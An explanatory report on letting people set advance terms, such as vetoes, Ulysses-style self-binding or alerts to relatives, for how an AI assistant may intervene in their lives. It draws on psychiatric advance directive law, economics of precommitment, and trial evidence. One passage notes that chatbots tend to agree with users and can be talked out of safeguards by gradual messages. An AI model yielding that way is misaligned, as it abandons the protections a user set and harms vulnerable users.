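# Letting people pre-commit to or veto future AI intervention in their lives

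## What does it mean to set terms in advance for AI's influence on your life?

An advance directive is an instruction that a person gives now about what others may do to them later, usually for a time when they cannot decide for themselves. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance directives to refuse a ventilator or a feeding tube, and some people with recurring mental illness use them to accept hospital treatment that they expect to resist. AI assistants raise a similar question. They can read private messages, handle purchases and talk with their users at any hour, so a person may want to decide beforehand what an assistant may do once their judgement slips. There is no established, general "AI advance directive", only a body of medical law and practice, a range of ordinary software settings, and a handful of proposals.

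Maya, a hypothetical user, has bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with mania, a state of high energy, little sleep and reckless confidence. She is well at the moment. She knows from past episodes how the next one will probably begin, so she gives her AI assistant three instructions. It should block large purchases, stop discussing her "mission" (the grand purpose that fills her messages whenever she falls ill), and alert her sister if she sleeps little and writes in a certain way, such as sending long, breathless messages at four in the morning. She adds that these instructions hold even if she objects at the time.

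The details have real counterparts. People in a manic episode may spend a great deal of money, and Matthé Scholten, an ethicist quoted by Ruhr-Universität Bochum, points out that the financial and social damage often comes before the illness is severe enough for compulsory treatment. Standing (2019), in *Using Ulysses Contracts to prevent patients from spiralling into relapse*, drew on the experience of a friend with bipolar disorder who had learned to recognise the signs of an approaching relapse, a phase Standing calls "spiralling". People in this state also use chatbots. The test scenarios in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) include simulated users who interpret their sleeplessness as genius, plan large financial bets, or dismiss the worries of friends and clinicians. The mission resembles spiritual or messianic revelation, one of three recurring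 patterns that Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design*, found in about 15 reported cases of delusions linked to chatbots.

### Veto, advance consent and proxy

Advance terms come in three shapes, and Maya's instructions contain something of each.

A veto, or advance refusal, forbids something. Her ban on talk about the mission is a veto because it forbids the assistant from discussing a subject it would otherwise discuss on request.

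Maya's advance consent permits her assistant to do things that would normally be serious overstepping, such as freezing her spending or writing to her relatives about her sleep. Her last clause, "even if I object", turns the consent into a self-binding directive, which many writers call a Ulysses contract. The clause strengthens her veto in the same way. Her instructions lack some features of the medical version, including a second signature. A psychiatric advance directive, which covers mental health treatment, can be written by the patient alone. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes the self-binding type as one that both the patient and a member of the treatment team sign, that consents to involuntary admission or treatment, and that the patient cannot cancel in the very circumstances it was written for.

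Self-binding directives are a form of precommitment, which means deliberately restricting one's own later options. Setting a phone app to lock oneself out of social media after 10 p.m. is also a precommitment, but with much less at stake.

A proxy makes decisions for someone who cannot. In medicine, this is usually a relative or friend whom the patient has appointed. Unlike a written instruction, a proxy can respond to events that nobody predicted. Maya doesn't explicitly appoint a proxy, but her instructions leave the assistant to judge whether tonight's messages match the pattern she described, which is a small part of a proxy's work. She could go further and let her sister approve purchases while the block is on, or let the AI system choose on her behalf. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores that last possibility for advance care planning, the process of working out what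 care a person would want after losing the ability to choose. Most of the earlier AI work it reviews is more modest: extracting a patient's preferences from records, predicting who needs a planning conversation and when, and guiding people through reflection on their values.

### What the AI might do

In this report, "AI intervention" means anything an AI system does that alters a person's choices, beliefs, relationships or affairs. The term is broad enough that it needs to be divided into kinds, because a person could sensibly welcome one kind of intervention and refuse another.

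*Alerting others.* The message to Maya's sister is the plain example. It discloses something private about her health, and nobody can unsend it.

Some terms require the AI to *withhold or limit* something, as with the purchase block and the refusal to discuss the mission. Software of this kind is already common. *SwitchTube* (2026) uses the term "commitment interface" for a tool that holds people to a goal they set while thinking clearly. Deciding how strict to make the limit is a persistent difficulty, because a limit the user can switch off with a tap may do nothing when it matters, while a badly chosen one they can't switch off traps them.

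Maya did not ask to be persuaded, but she probably will be, since even a polite refusal to talk about the mission may influence her beliefs. Under the audit framework, a chatbot behaves well when it gently steers a manic user towards grounding, sleep and professional help. Most people would agree, but this is still an attempt to change her mind, and none of her three instructions authorises it.

*Acting in the person's name.* An AI that cancels an order Maya has already placed is dealing with the shop as her representative, whereas one that blocks a purchase is only setting a limit. Some products already act for users in this way. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match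 policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. With a standing permission, the user instead authorises a whole class of actions once, and the authority stays in force for later ones.

### How a directive starts and stops

A medical case best illustrates four more terms. Suppose a woman in England signs a document, before a witness, refusing a ventilator if she has a severe stroke. English law requires an advance refusal of life-prolonging treatment to be written, signed and witnessed, and to specify the treatment and the circumstances.

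For years the document has no effect because she has decision-making capacity, meaning she can understand, weigh and express the decision at hand. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a patient may have the capacity to choose lunch but not surgery. Then she has the stroke and cannot communicate. This is activation, when the directive starts to govern what is done. According to *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, a directive that is clearly established and fits the circumstances now has the same standing in English law as a competent adult's decision made on the spot. If she had torn it up a month earlier and told her doctor, that would have been revocation, her own cancellation of it. If the doctors accept that the directive is valid but ventilate her anyway, that is an override, someone else's decision not to follow it.

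The stroke case is simpler because the patient is silent. In a manic episode, Maya will talk, argue and insist that she has never felt better, and she may tell the assistant to forget everything she said in March. Is she revoking her instructions, or is this what they were written to withstand? In most laws, the answer depends on her capacity. *The Choice to Limit Choice*, an American law review note, distinguishes the competence needed to make a directive, the test for activating it, and the competence needed to revoke it. A statute can set each of these differently.

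Writers on self-binding disagree about which situation it is for. Under the model in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, clinicians may enforce a patient's directive only if they conclude that she cannot make treatment decisions, and the directive helps them assess this by recording what her illness looks like. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes the typical contract as operating when the patient is "most likely legally competent". The first kind of directive protects a person's decisions from her illness. The second needs a much stronger defence, because it lets a person's earlier choice override her later one while she is still able to choose.

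A self-binding directive is most useful when early warning signs appear at the start of an episode, before the person's savings are gone, but that is also when loss of capacity is hardest to establish. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this difficulty as the main concern holding back a widely accepted model. Maya's triggers, short sleep and a style of writing, also appear in new parents and people with deadlines.

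### Where the idea comes from

The name "Ulysses contract" goes back to Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses, wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release.

The modern legal instrument is much younger. Luis Kutner, an Illinois lawyer, proposed the "living will" in a 1967 speech and published it in a law journal in 1969. He drew on inheritance law, reasoning that if people can direct what happens to their property after death, they might also direct their medical care for a time when they are alive but unable to speak. Kutner's living will was mainly for refusing treatment.

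Psychiatry adopted the idea and partly reversed it. From the 1970s onwards, advocates promoted directives in which people with severe episodic illness, having learned how much harm late treatment can do, asked clinicians to treat them even if they later refused. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, a fierce critic of coercion, wrote of a "psychiatric will" that a person could use to refuse or request involuntary treatment, and Howell and colleagues wrote of "binding voluntary commitment". Proposals covered addiction as well as bipolar disorder. Legislation has been slow to follow. The Netherlands has had rules for self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few people there complete one.

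### Proposals about AI, and what they borrow

The closest published proposal to Maya's instructions is the "digital advance statement" suggested by Morrin and colleagues, which would build a patient's relapse-prevention plan into the behaviour of the AI system they use. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) explains that the patient, ideally with a clinician, writes standing instructions that list the themes of past delusions and the early signs of relapse, and that give "permission for the AI to gently intervene if these patterns re-emerge". The patient may also write a message to their future self, for the system to show when they seem to be losing touch with reality. Maya's mission would be one of the listed themes and her short nights one of the signs, but her purchase block goes well beyond gentle intervention. The scheme is untested. In the 2025 preprint of *Delusions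 by design*, Morrin and colleagues called for urgent trials designed with patients and clinicians, and the 2026 version still presents the statements as a proposed safeguard.

Philosophers have also asked when such restrictions would be justified. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) accepts some paternalism by AI systems (interference with people for their own good) if the person starts the arrangement to prevent specific behaviour they can foresee, and accepts limits that are narrow in both duration and extent. Maya started the arrangement herself, and her history lets her foresee the behaviour. But she has set no end date, and "large purchases" is vague. On this test, her instructions need redrafting before anyone considers whether they should bind her.

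*Meaningful human command* (2023) uses advance care directives as a model for commanding autonomous weapons, so that the officer who gives the instruction stays responsible for what the machine does later. It is a useful precedent on responsibility, but it has little bearing on Maya, whose instructions concern what happens to herself.

Existing products support part of this arrangement. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users of dots define what the agent may do without asking. But OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they can pause it at any time, so Maya could undo her arrangement in the middle of an episode. That is the right default for ordinary software, but it means that the part of her plan she cares about most, that it holds even when she objects, is based on an analogy with psychiatry. The ideas that an AI system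 could activate a directive by judging her capacity, and that anyone would be accountable to her if it ignored one, are based on the same analogy.

### Where the analogy may fail

A hospital has its own interests, but a doctor owes the patient duties that a court can enforce. Maya's assistant is a company's product. The company can change its behaviour with an update, or withdraw it along with her instructions. The company may also earn more when she talks more. Morrin and colleagues attribute part of the danger to chatbots being built to maximise engagement and affirmation. Maya is very engaged when she writes about her mission until dawn, so honouring her veto could mean losing the hours when she uses the assistant most.

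Another difference is that a living will goes unused until one grave decision arises, whereas Dots are always on. Each can also connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Maya's assistant has to monitor her sleep and writing all year to catch a few bad nights, so her directive involves constant surveillance. It also produces false alarms. If the check misfires on one healthy day in a hundred, then in a year with a single episode her sister would receive three or four false alerts and one true one, and might well have stopped reading them before the true one arrived. Maya also can't foresee everything a general-purpose assistant will be able to do a year from now, which is one reason *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats consent at the first interaction as inadequate.

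The same work raises the possibility that an assistant shapes its user's preferences, beliefs and values over time. The AI may then have helped produce either the directive or the later objection to it, whereas a ventilator doesn't influence a patient's opinion of ventilators.

Ulysses' crew had wax in their ears and could hear neither the Sirens nor their captain, so nothing he said could move them. But Maya's assistant processes every word she writes, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. Sapatkin, citing work by Morrin and colleagues, also reports that safety mechanisms can miss delusional content that builds up gradually, even if they would react to the same content arriving all at once. Maya could therefore talk the assistant out of following her instructions over a week of reasonable-sounding messages, without ever ordering it to drop them.

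## Why would someone bind a future self, and does it help?

Maya wants her assistant to hold out against her because an illness distorts her judgement. Many healthy people also bind themselves, and economists had an explanation for this before psychiatry had self-binding directives.

Robert Strotz, an American economist, showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) that a person can choose the best available plan and later abandon it, even though they have learned nothing new. This happens when the weight they give to an event does not fall at a constant rate as the event moves further into the future. Strotz argued that someone who foresees this can either precommit or settle for the best plan they will actually carry out.

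The economist Thomas Schelling was already known for showing that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. From the late 1970s he applied the idea to individuals, describing a person as something like two people who take turns being in charge. One of his examples was a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. Patients could write a letter that would ruin them if it were sent, such as a doctor's confession to the state medical board, and leave it with the clinic. The clinic then ran random drug tests and mailed the letter if it found cocaine.

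### Why plans come apart at midnight

Economists usually describe this change of heart with a formula that Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson made standard in the 1990s:

value now = u(0) + β · Σ δ^t · u(t)

Here u(0) is what the person gets now and u(t) is what they get t days from now, summed over all later days. δ represents ordinary patience, and each day of delay multiplies the value of an event by δ. β applies once to everything that happens later, however long the delay. A person whose β is below 1 is present-biased.

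Daniel, a hypothetical user in good health, likes talking to a chatbot late at night. A session gives him 6 units of enjoyment at the time, and the lost sleep makes the next day 10 units worse. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, he gives anything in the future half weight, however far off it is.

The day before, the session's pleasure and its later harm are both in the future, so Daniel halves both. He values the session at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 and resolves to go to bed on time. At midnight the pleasure is immediate and he halves only the harm, so the session is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 to him and he opens the app.

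Ordinary impatience can't produce this reversal. If β is 1, the session is worth 6 − 10δ at midnight and δ(6 − 10δ) the day before. These values have the same sign however low δ is, so if Daniel were merely impatient, he might still stay up every night, but he would have planned to the day before.

### What a lock costs

The day before, Daniel has a reason to lock himself out, because an ordinary session would leave him 4 worse off (10 − 6). The halving doesn't change this choice because at that point it applies to both the pleasure and the harm.

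There is also a chance, p, that Daniel will urgently need the chatbot tonight, perhaps to make sense of a frightening symptom. The session would then be worth 30, minus 10 for lost sleep, so a lock he can't override would leave him 20 worse off. The lock's expected value is 4(1 − p) − 20p, or 4 − 24p, which is positive only if p is below 1/6. Daniel should therefore still want the lock if he has a real need one night in ten, but at one night in five it would do him more harm than good.

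That lock is a hard limit, which the person can't lift until it expires. A soft limit can be lifted by doing something tedious, such as waiting ten minutes or filling in a dull form. Suppose the tedium counts as a loss of 2. On an ordinary night the session is worth only 1 to Daniel at midnight, so he goes to bed. On an urgent night it is worth 30 − 5 = 25, so he accepts the loss of 2 and gets his answer. The soft limit is therefore worth 4(1 − p) − 2p, or 4 − 6p.

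| Chance of urgent need | Value of hard limit | Value of soft limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 in 4 | −2 | 2.5 |

The soft limit does best in every row, and any price between 1 and 25 would keep Daniel out on ordinary nights and let him in on urgent ones. But this only works if Daniel can still tell an urge from an emergency at midnight. Maya can't rely on that. In a manic episode, a conversation about her mission might feel worth 40 to her, although it does her no more good than Daniel's session does him. She would then pay up to 35 for it, more than a calm person would pay in a real emergency. Any price high enough to keep her out would also keep out someone in a real emergency. A soft limit is therefore the better tool against temptation, but there is a case for a hard one when people can no longer judge how urgent their need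 is.

Someone else could also hold the key, but they would have to be awake to use it. If Maya's sister opens the lock in nine out of ten emergencies, and at no other time, the expected loss falls from 20p to 2p and the lock is worth 4 − 6p, the same as Daniel's soft limit.

This result depends on how bad the worst night could be. If the urgent session is worth 1,000 instead of 30, because the user is suicidal and the chatbot would have put them in touch with help, a hard lock is worthwhile only if such nights are rarer than about 1 in 250. So even a strict limit needs an exception for danger to life.

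### Why should the earlier self win?

These sums are worked out from the standpoint of the day before. From the standpoint of midnight, the lock leaves Daniel worse off by 1. A quick defence of his earlier view is that he holds it again when he gets up in the morning. Counting the days Maya holds each view won't settle her case, though, because a manic episode can last for weeks.

The usual defence of self-binding is that it extends autonomy. On this view, freedom means being able to live by one's own considered decisions, and people have less of it if they can't make decisions that last. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, collected the reasons for and against such directives from 50 academic articles, and 38 of the articles contained some version of this argument. In 18 of them, the directive promotes decisions by the authentic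 self, meaning the person when well. Seven argued that it is paternalistic to deny people these directives, reversing an old objection. Stephenson and colleagues counted a reason whenever it appeared in an article, whether or not the article endorsed it.

Only two of the 50 articles relied on weakness of will, which is much closer to Daniel's problem. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (2025) discusses a pure case, in which a person knows that staying away from a former partner is best but doesn't trust their willpower to do it. Such a person agrees with their earlier self even while giving in, whereas Maya, mid-episode, would say that her earlier self was wrong. Anyone defending her earlier choice therefore has to show that her later judgement is impaired, which is harder to show than weakness of will.

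Regret is some evidence of this. In the German interviews for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, one mental health service user recalled a manic episode in which colleagues tried and failed to have a legal guardian appointed. The user destroyed a great deal during that time, and had often wished since that the colleagues had succeeded.

The worry that self-binding would reduce autonomy was also common, appearing in 26 of the 50 articles. One form of it comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, because the seller uses their freedom to abolish it. Stephenson and colleagues found writers who apply this argument to self-binding directives, saying that the patient signs away the liberty that made the signature valid. The comparison is far-fetched for a lock that expires at breakfast, but it becomes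 more convincing as a restriction lasts longer and covers more. Maya's instructions have no end date, which makes them more open to this objection than they needed to be.

Another doubt comes from Jon Elster, the social theorist who did most to make Ulysses the emblem of precommitment. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued instead that constitutions often bind other people, and that their framers may write them in the heat of a crisis. Elster was writing about politics, but both points also apply to individuals. An anxious relative or a hospital short of beds may want a directive more than the patient does, and 13 of the articles in the review raised the possibility of undue influence to accept treatment or admission. Maya may also write her instructions while still frightened and ashamed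 after an episode, and bind herself more tightly than she would six months later.

The most basic objection is that an earlier wish has no special authority just because it came first. Fifteen articles questioned whether past wishes should take priority over present ones. *Consent in flux* (2026) applies this objection to brain–computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a machine. Suppose a research participant agrees before surgery that the team may remove the implant later, then changes her mind after living with it. The paper argues that if she is still competent, her earlier agreement should not automatically override a preference informed by experience.

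Experience can favour either side. Daniel has had hundreds of midnights and Maya has come through several episodes, so both know what they are ruling out. A person who forbids a kind of AI help they have never tried is more like the participant before surgery, and their veto deserves less deference if they later change their mind while thinking clearly.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

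Ethicists had debated self-binding for decades before anyone asked many patients about it. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports on the largest attempt to ask them. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question was whether it would be a good idea for an advance care plan to hold even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder in the final sample, 719 (77%) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 120 were neutral and 90 were against.

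The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave in their own words. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favour, and 411 of the supporters said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Few mentioned practical benefits such as earlier treatment. Supporters had no less experience of coercion than opponents; 36% of supporters had been compulsorily detained, compared with 25% of opponents.

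Of the 65 people who gave reasons for rejecting the idea, 26 believed that thinking during an episode could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but expected that no psychiatrist would believe this. About half of the opponents raised practical problems, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the document. Only 12 of all 565 respondents worried that the document would be enforced before the person had lost capacity, although this problem has troubled ethicists and lawyers most.

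These figures don't show how common support is among people with bipolar disorder generally. The response rate, counting carers, was 5.6%, and those who gave reasons were mostly well-educated white British women. The question also opened with the statement that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea. Approving of a directive in a survey is also much easier than signing one. The survey does show that a substantial number of people who have been severely ill want this option and can explain why.

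### What happens when people lock things

Outside psychiatry, researchers have tested binding commitments, often by experiment. In the best-known example, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account they could not draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so an ordinary saver had no reason to want it, but 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer than in the control group. That comparison includes clients who turned the account down, so the difference can't simply be due to volunteers being keener to save. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open the account, as Strotz's theory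 would predict.

Smoking was harder to change. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Filipino smokers a contract under which they paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and a surprise test at twelve months found that the effect had lasted. That is a respectable result given that only 11% of them signed up, but about two-thirds of those who signed failed the test.

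A person can therefore incur the penalty of a commitment and still not get the benefit. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) describes another Philippine experiment, in which savers chose their own penalty for missing a payment, and 55% defaulted and paid it. John attributes this to people who only partly understood their own weakness and so picked penalties too small to stop them. Similarly, if Daniel's soft limit carried a penalty of 0.5, he would stay up anyway, incur the penalty and be worse off than with no limit.

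Evidence from phone use is closer to the case of chatbots. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for social media and other tempting apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, but some participants could snooze a limit immediately, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others could not snooze it at all. Without being paid to cut down, the group that could set limits used the tempting apps for 22 fewer minutes a day over twelve weeks, a fall of 16%. The researchers' model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems, so the limits eliminated perhaps half of the use caused by those problems.

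The one-day delay is worth copying because it lets people change their minds, but only a day ahead, when Daniel values his session at −2.

Gambling self-exclusion is the closest everyday parallel to a self-binding directive, because the gambler asks a business to turn them away when they later want to come in. They sign an agreement that bans them from a casino or website, sometimes for months and sometimes for life. *Prevention of Problem Gambling* (2012), by Robert Williams, Beverly West and Robert Simpson, puts enrolment at only 0.6% to 7% of problem gamblers in Canada.

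Many people who enrol in casino self-exclusion break the ban. For *Analysis of a Casino's Self-Exclusion Program* (2000), Robert Ladouceur and colleagues questioned people in Quebec who had previously excluded themselves. During the ban, 30% had stopped gambling completely, but 36% had gone back to the casino and half had gambled on other games. For *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people who had enrolled four to ten years earlier in Missouri, where the ban was for life. Most had cut down or quit gambling, even though half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded. The researchers attributed the benefit more to enrolling than to enforcement.

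This evidence is weaker than the experiments, since people tend to exclude themselves when things are at their worst and some would have improved anyway. It still points to two problems that a lock on an AI system would share. Enforcement is imperfect, and a ban covers only the premises of whoever agreed to it, just as a user who has locked one chatbot can open another in seconds.

### Do psychiatric directives keep people out of hospital?

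Psychiatric trials have tested whether planning for a crisis reduces compulsory admissions, which patients often find traumatic. In *Interventions to reduce compulsory psychiatric admissions*, De Jong, Kamperman and colleagues (2016) pooled 13 randomised trials of various methods. In the trials of advance statements, with 1,102 patients, people who planned for a crisis this way were 23% less likely to have a compulsory admission (risk ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). Community treatment orders, which impose conditions on patients living outside hospital, had no significant effect (risk ratio 0.95, 0.81 to 1.10).

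Molyneaux, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Crisis-planning interventions for people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder*, updated the analysis and found a 25% reduction across five trials (0.75, 0.61 to 0.93). Four of the five trials were already in the earlier analysis, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Three of the five showed no significant effect on their own. Leaving out one trial with many dropouts changes the estimate to 0.78 and extends its interval to 1.01, just past the point of no effect. The largest trial found no benefit. Nearly half of its plans came out of routine clinical meetings, and many of the patients interviewed later couldn't distinguish the planning meeting from their routine ones.

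The strongest single result since then comes from *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022), a French study of 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all had a compulsory admission in the previous year. Half received a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with their own experience of mental illness who is trained to support others. Over the next twelve months, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group, or roughly one fewer person compulsorily admitted for every eight who received the offer. The directive group also reported fewer symptoms and a greater sense of recovery, although about a third of participants missed the final interview.

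In the control group, 79 people went into hospital, all with at least one compulsory admission. In the directive group, 70 people went in, 17 of them only voluntarily. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in how people entered hospital, and less in whether they did. Molyneaux and colleagues found the same pattern, with no clear fall in total admissions (0.90, 0.74 to 1.09).

The written instructions can't account for much of the benefit either. Just over half of the French group (107 people) completed a directive, 29 used one in a crisis, and staff complied with 22. Yet 26 fewer people had a compulsory admission than in the control group, which was almost the same size. Some of the benefit probably came from making the plan, or from the peer worker. Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues (2014) suspected something similar about their Dutch trial, reported in *Effect of Crisis Plans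 on Admissions and Emergency Visits*. In that trial, 10% of patients who planned with a clinician had a court-ordered admission, compared with 16% of those who planned with a patient advocate and 26% of the control group. The researchers speculated that clinicians who had helped to write a plan felt surer of what to do and stepped in earlier.

More recent work is less decisive. *Feasibility testing and preliminary trial of a crisis planning and monitoring intervention* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2025) tested a year-long programme with 80 patients in England. The programme combined a crisis plan with regular check-ins and an optional "message to future self", much like the one that Morrin and colleagues want chatbots to display. Among those with data, 74.3% of the programme group avoided another detention, against 67.6% of the control group. The trial was designed to find out whether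 a larger one is feasible, and it was far too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. *Supported Decision-Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) found two studies in which people who planned with a facilitator had fewer hospital admissions of all kinds than the comparison group, and nine with no significant difference.

The meaning of the disappointing results is disputed. *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* (2026) compares the trials to testing a drug without checking that anybody took it. If no one wrote the plan properly, or could find it in a crisis, a null result doesn't show that plans are useless. That is a fair point about the idea, but a patient deciding whether to write a plan needs to know how well it will work in a real hospital. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental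 Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) counted 77 advance choice documents, the English version of these plans, when a London mental health trust introduced them. Patients found writing them empowering but doubted that anyone would read or follow them in a crisis.

None of these studies tests self-binding. Molyneaux and colleagues state that none of the plans in their five trials was legally enforceable, and psychiatric directives in France had no formal legal framework. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such directives lower rates of involuntary hospitalisation, but it uses the term for every kind of crisis document, including self-binding ones.

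The usual measure of success is also wrong for self-binding directives. As Stephenson and colleagues point out, trials of advance planning measure success by how many admissions they prevent, while the point of a self-binding directive is to request one. A fair trial would have to measure whether patients kept their money, jobs and relationships, and ask them after recovery whether they were glad that someone had enforced the directive. If a directive got Maya into hospital against her will on the third day of an episode, with her savings intact, her admission would have counted as a failure in the existing trials.

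## When may a person take back an advance instruction?

Maya is three days into an episode, and her assistant has just blocked an order for £6,000 of recording equipment. She types that she has thought about it and no longer agrees to any of this. If that message cancels her instructions, they never bound her, because anyone in the state she was planning for would send it. But if no message can cancel them, she would still be bound by them even after she had been well for a year and calmly decided she no longer wanted them.

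Lawmakers have dealt with this dilemma in different ways. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) compares Switzerland, the Netherlands and Germany, and finds that the Dutch and German rules are nearly opposite. According to *Competency for Creation, Use, and Revocation of Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Srebnik and Kim, 2006), many US states let patients revoke a psychiatric advance directive only while they have capacity, although many patients would prefer one they can always revoke.

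| Rule | Example | What the person must do | Whom it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free revocation | Living wills in Washington State | Revoke at any time, in any mental state | Someone whose illness makes them cancel |
| Only with capacity | Psychiatric directives in many US states; advance refusals in England | Have capacity when revoking | Someone whom assessors wrongly find incapable |
| Same formalities as making | Self-binding directives in the Netherlands | Meet the conditions for writing one all over again | Someone well who wants to get out quickly |
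| No formalities | Advance directives in Germany | Make the change of mind known | Someone who cancels in a passing mood |
| Signer chooses beforehand | Mental health directives in Washington State | Revoke in writing; without capacity, only if they kept that right when signing | Someone who made the wrong choice when signing |

Dutch law uses a capacity test to limit when a person may revoke a self-binding directive, and formal requirements to govern how. Before a person can make a directive, someone must assess their capacity. The document must also state when involuntary treatment should begin, what care it may include, how long it may last, how long the document stays valid and whom to contact. Gloeckler and colleagues explain that the same conditions apply to revoking it. The assessment is meant to stop patients from revoking during an episode, when they would probably fail it, but a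 healthy patient who no longer wants the arrangement needs one too.

### Cancelling a refusal and cancelling a consent

Germany can make directives easy to revoke because they mostly refuse treatment. A German advance refusal binds doctors even when the patient is under involuntary commitment, so signing one can put a person's health at serious risk. Gloeckler and colleagues point out that letting someone revoke a refusal easily carries much less risk, since the person then receives care. Dutch self-binding directives authorize treatment that the person may later resist, so they would be useless if resisting were enough to cancel them.

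Washington State lets residents revoke a living will freely, but it has much stricter rules for revoking a mental health directive, which can be used to consent to treatment in advance.

A rough calculation shows how much the direction matters. Let q be the chance that a person's objection is a sincere change of mind, T the harm of holding them to the instruction if it is, and R the harm of releasing them if it isn't. Holding them to the instruction does less expected harm than releasing them when qT < (1 − q)R, or q < R / (R + T). The numbers below are invented, but their rough proportions are plausible.

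| Instruction | T | R | Hold the person to it if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a ventilator | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Consent to two weeks in hospital | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Block on large purchases | 1 | 20 | 95% |

If a patient who once refused a ventilator now asks for one, doctors should nearly always believe her, because she would die if they wrongly doubted her. R isn't zero even here, since a Jehovah's Witness who accepts blood while delirious may survive to regard the transfusion as a grave wrong. There is more reason to keep Maya's purchase block in place, because if her change of mind is sincere, she loses only a few days' use of some microphones.

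The right rule for her alert is less clear. If she has fallen out with her sister since March, the message would give private information about her sleep to someone she no longer trusts, and nobody could undo that. Data-protection law also has its own rules on withdrawing consent, which could let her stop the monitoring the alert depends on. A single revocation rule would therefore be wrong for at least one of her instructions.

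Not everyone will accept this way of deciding. On a common view in medical law, an adult with capacity may refuse treatment no matter how bad the calculated result is, so q matters only after the person loses capacity.

### When conduct does the cancelling

People can also abandon an instruction without ever mentioning it. The English case *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003) concerned AE, a 24-year-old woman from an originally Muslim family who had followed her mother into the Jehovah's Witnesses. In 2001 she signed a directive refusing blood transfusions. Two years later she was gravely ill and unable to communicate, and her doctors believed she needed blood. Her father told the court that she had become engaged to a Muslim man, promised to return to Islam and stopped going to the Witnesses' meetings.

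AE had never withdrawn the document, but Mr Justice Munby held that it rested entirely on her faith and stopped applying once she gave up that faith. Anyone relying on an advance refusal had to prove that it still applied, and the court would resolve real doubt in favour of preserving life. He also held that nobody can make such a refusal irrevocable or attach formal conditions to revoking it. He compared trying to do so to signing away one's liberty by becoming a slave, an example Mill had also used.

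Parliament kept part of this approach in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. A person with capacity can withdraw an advance refusal at any time without putting it in writing. The refusal also becomes invalid if the person has done anything else "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". This second rule doesn't mention capacity, so it could cover what people do after losing it.

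The Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who lack capacity, applied the rule in *Re PW* (2021). The patient was an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with dementia who had refused blood in a document signed twenty years earlier. Since then she had given her children a power of attorney without mentioning the refusal, and had asked staff to remove a do-not-resuscitate notice. Mr Justice Poole found that her refusal was no longer valid, though the evidence against it was weaker than in AE's case because she had never left her religion. Similarly, doctors in Switzerland need not follow a directive if they have reasonable doubts about whether it reflects the patient's current wishes.

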